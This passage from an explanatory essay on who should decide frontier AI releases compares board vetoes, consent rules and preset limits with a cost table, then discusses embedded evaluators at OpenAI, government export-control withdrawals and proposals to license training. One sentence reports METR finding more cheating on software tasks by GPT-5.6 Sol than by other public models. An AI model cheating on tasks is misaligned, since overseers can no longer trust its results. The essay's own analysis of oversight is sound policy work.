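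Now suppose the board can lift the veto. The same head of safety blocks the launch, and the chief executive appeals to the directors. If they trust the most optimistic expert, they lift the veto, publish their reasons and release the model on schedule.

The table adds the cost of delay to the expected cost of an attack.

| Design | Outcome | Total cost if the risk is 0.05% | If it is 0.32% | If it is 2% |
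|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset limit | Vetted laboratories only | $0.73 billion | $0.86 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Two consents | Three-month delay | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Veto the board can lift | General release | $0.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $20 billion |

Each outcome is the cheapest at one of the three levels of risk, so no design is best at every level. But waiting costs at most $0.5 billion more than the best choice and the vetted release at most $0.7 billion more, while a general release could cost $19 billion more. A board that cannot tell which expert is right should therefore choose either waiting or the vetted release. If the delay cost $40 billion, perhaps because doctors needed the model during an epidemic, general release would be the cheapest choice at all three levels.

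The results also depend on who holds each post. A head of safety who trusted the optimistic expert would have agreed to the launch under two consents and would not have used the veto. The preset limit would still have allowed only the vetted release, as long as the same experts supplied the estimates. Directors who had to disclose publicly that they had relied on the lowest estimate might have preferred release to the vetted laboratories instead.

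### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders can give a board evidence that executives have not selected. Until recently they mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Companies also controlled what the testers published. METR (2026) detected more cheating on software tasks in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same tools. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before METR could publish that finding.

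In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced in November provide less. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine selected alignment tests and a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce accepts no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.

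Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks Goodfire's part, which mainly produces findings for OpenAI's own researchers, looks like contract work.

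Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal staff messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the organisations (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR, 2026).

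None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to stop a release. But Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with it directly, so executives cannot soften the findings before the committee sees them. This helps a committee that may have no technical staff of its own.

Six weeks is also slow by the standards of recent launches. An assessment that began with OpenAI's first public warning about Astra would have ended about two weeks after the launch. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns. A board could go further and refuse to vote on a launch until the assessors have reported.

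### Government power over release

A government can stop a release that everyone inside the company supports. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

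The withdrawal lasted 19 days. If the two models earned half of an annual revenue of $30 billion, it cost Anthropic up to about $780 million in sales, though some customers probably switched to its older models. It is hard to judge whether the public benefited, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information. Elected officials have a better claim than a chief executive to decide what risks the public should bear, but that claim is weaker when they give no reasons. Withholding the framework also prevents developers from preparing to meet its standard.

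Dario Amodei (2026) wants Congress to give the government authority to block risky training. His proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Blocking training would work earlier than blocking a release, so it could prevent accidents like the Hugging Face breach. It would also come before a company had spent the money that makes a launch hard to refuse. But officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist, so they would sometimes block a harmless one and lose all its benefits.

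David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In September Sacks had said that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The charge has some force, because a rich company can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and a compulsory wait could protect whichever company is ahead.

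Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of Amodei's motives, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. But his conclusion, that society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. Self-interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law, but a poor reason to leave releases to the developers, who are just as self-interested when they decide alone. Congress could make capture less likely by applying the power only to severe risks and the largest developers, and by requiring officials to publish their reasons and allow a quick appeal.

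A senior official at an agency with this power could still overrule its scientists, as Peter Marks did at the FDA over Elevidys. Congress may not create such an agency soon, since Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).
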